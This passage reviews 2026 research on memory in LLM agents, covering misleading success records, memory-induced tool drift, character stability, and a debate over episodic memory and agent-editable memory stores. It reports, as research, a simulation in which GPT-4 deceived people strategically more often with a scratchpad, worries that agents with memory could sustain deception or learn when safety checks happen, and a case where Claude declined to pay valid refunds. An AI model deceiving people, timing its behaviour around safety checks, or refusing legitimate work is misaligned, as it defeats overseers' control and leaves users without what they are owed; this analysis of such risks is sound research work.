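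Records of past successes can make an AI agent perform worse. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents household tasks in a simulated home. One model completed 72.4% of them with no retrieved records and only 20.1% with full records of earlier successes. The researchers traced the drop to outdated commands in the records, despite its resemblance to Price's trouble with too many memories. Cutting the records to about an eighth of their length raised success only to 23.1%. Correcting the 19 lines, out of 877, that used an outdated form of command raised it to 82.1%, with the records almost as long as before. With records made under the current rules, success was 79.9%.

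This experiment contradicts the idea that a large number of memories would overwhelm an agent, at least at the lengths tested. It supports checking whether an old record still applies. Shorter records weren't always better either. On a travel-planning test, a larger model produced acceptable plans 0.3% of the time without past records, 6.4% with condensed records and 11.3% with full ones.

The study of compulsive daydreamers raised the possibility that false memories harm a person's self-concept more than missing ones do. Whether false records harm an agent's work more than missing ones depends on the task. An agent that could already do the household chores did better with no record than with a misleading one, but an agent that needed information about the refund could do nothing without it. None of these experiments tested whether false records change how an agent describes itself, so extending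 the daydreamer finding to an agent's self-concept rests only on analogy.

Summaries can introduce errors. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can gradually change the strength of a stored preference. The paper gives an example but doesn't measure how often this happens. McKinnon has a similar problem if other people's retellings of her life change. The risk of such changes is a good reason to keep the original record.

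### Whether memory keeps an agent's character stable

The cases of K.C. and D.B. suggest that an agent might keep a consistent character without remembering what it has done. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Elder-Sim*. They built simulated older people with set scores on five personality traits and gave them the same situations repeatedly. Agreement between repeated tests was at least 0.85 out of 1 in every version, including one that had only written instructions about who it was.

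Adding long-term memory raised accuracy in distinguishing the characters from 83.3% to 88.9%. Adding a structured account of each character's beliefs and ways of coping raised it to 94.4%, and also produced the largest gain in consistency between answers about the same trait. These percentages would fit 36 test cases, in which case adding memory produced only two more correct identifications. For these characters, a description of what they were like seems to have mattered at least as much as a record of what had happened to them.

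*AI YOU Town* also provides evidence against the idea that a more complete history always makes a character more stable. Over 100 turns of conversation, eight characters with periodic reminders from memory scored 4.48 out of 5 for staying true to their roles. With fixed instructions and the full history, they scored 3.61. However, a language model gave the scores, and it may have favoured answers that repeated the reminders.

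Stored information can even make an agent behave worse. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored facts about a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then gave agents tasks to which these traits were irrelevant. All eight models chose worse tool settings, in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the stored facts were neutral. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke the problem, so it is presumably less common in ordinary use. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found a similar shift in how models reasoned when giving open-ended advice.

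Agent experiments therefore support the lesson that a consistent character doesn't require memories of events, but only for assigned roles. They contradict the lesson that more memory makes character more stable, if it is taken as a general rule. These studies measured traits, style and choices of settings. They did not track an agent's honesty or concern for others over months of work, which would be a better test of its values.

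Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, also puts values ahead of memory. It notes that Claude "can lack persistent memory" and can run as many instances at once. Anthropic encourages Claude to work out what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself, without assuming that the human answers apply, and hopes that Claude's sense of security will come from its relationship with its own values and ways of engaging with the world. This is close to Shaftesbury's idea that he would be himself wherever he carried his outlook and character.

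The document describes Anthropic's aims and is not evidence that it has achieved them. Anthropic acknowledges in it that training is imperfect and that parts of Claude's character may not fit the description. It also leaves open how Claude should feel about losing its memory at the end of a conversation. The human cases make it plausible that a character could last without memories of events, but they can't show that many instances with the same values would be one self.

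### The dispute over episodic memory for agents

*Position* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need episodic memory to work well over long periods. It defines episodic memory by five properties: the memory lasts, the agent can reason about it explicitly, it forms after a single event, it concerns that particular event, and it includes the circumstances, such as when and why the event happened. The definition does not require re-experiencing the event. According to the paper, no current method has all five properties. The working context has most of them but doesn't last, memory stores often omit an event's circumstances, and training usually needs many examples.

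Their solution is to move experiences from the working context into a store, and later to build the general lessons into the weights. They argue that longer contexts or better stores would not be enough, because the cost would keep growing and compression would lose important details. Complete transcripts were expensive in Mishra and Mishra's experiments, which supports the point about cost. But a plain summary worked well there when facts changed, so some long-running work evidently needs much less than all five properties. People with SDAM hold demanding jobs without reliving their pasts, which suggests the same, though only by analogy.

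DeChant accepts that episodic memory would make agents more capable and worries partly for that reason. An agent that remembers what it has done and said could keep up a complicated deception. In one simulation, GPT-4 deceived people strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. An agent could also retain private information, learn when safety checks usually happen, or draw the wrong lesson from an event. A household robot that saw its owner fetch sugar from a neighbour might later walk into the neighbour's flat to get some, having missed that the owner asked first.

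The same memories could make agents safer, because people could use them to see what an agent had done and try to explain why. People could also withhold an agent's own history from it much more easily than facts available on the internet. DeChant therefore proposes that people should be able to understand an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, but that the agent should not be able to edit them.

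Anthropic's file-based stores fit the first three principles fairly well but not the fourth, because Claude can change and delete its own files by default. Anthropic offers a read-only setting. It also keeps earlier versions of each memory for at least 30 days, which would let a developer discover a change but not prevent it. The proposal by Pink and colleagues conflicts with the third principle, because nobody can yet reliably remove an experience once training has built it into the weights, and every agent that uses those weights would carry it.

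A workable compromise might be to store the agent's lasting records outside its weights, in a short, current summary that it reads before each task and a dated log that it can consult but not alter. Experiments support using the summary. The agent should probably consult the log only when a question concerns the past itself, because Mishra and Mishra found that a list of current facts worked better alone than when combined with a search of old records.

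The log should also record who agreed to what. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 complete transcripts, it completed only 75% of the tasks with changed refunds. It quoted the right amounts but sometimes declined to pay them, saying that the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. A person with SDAM who finds an unfamiliar promise in an old email can ask a spouse or colleague whether it is genuine. The agent asked for a supervisor's confirmation, which may well have been right for a disputed refund.
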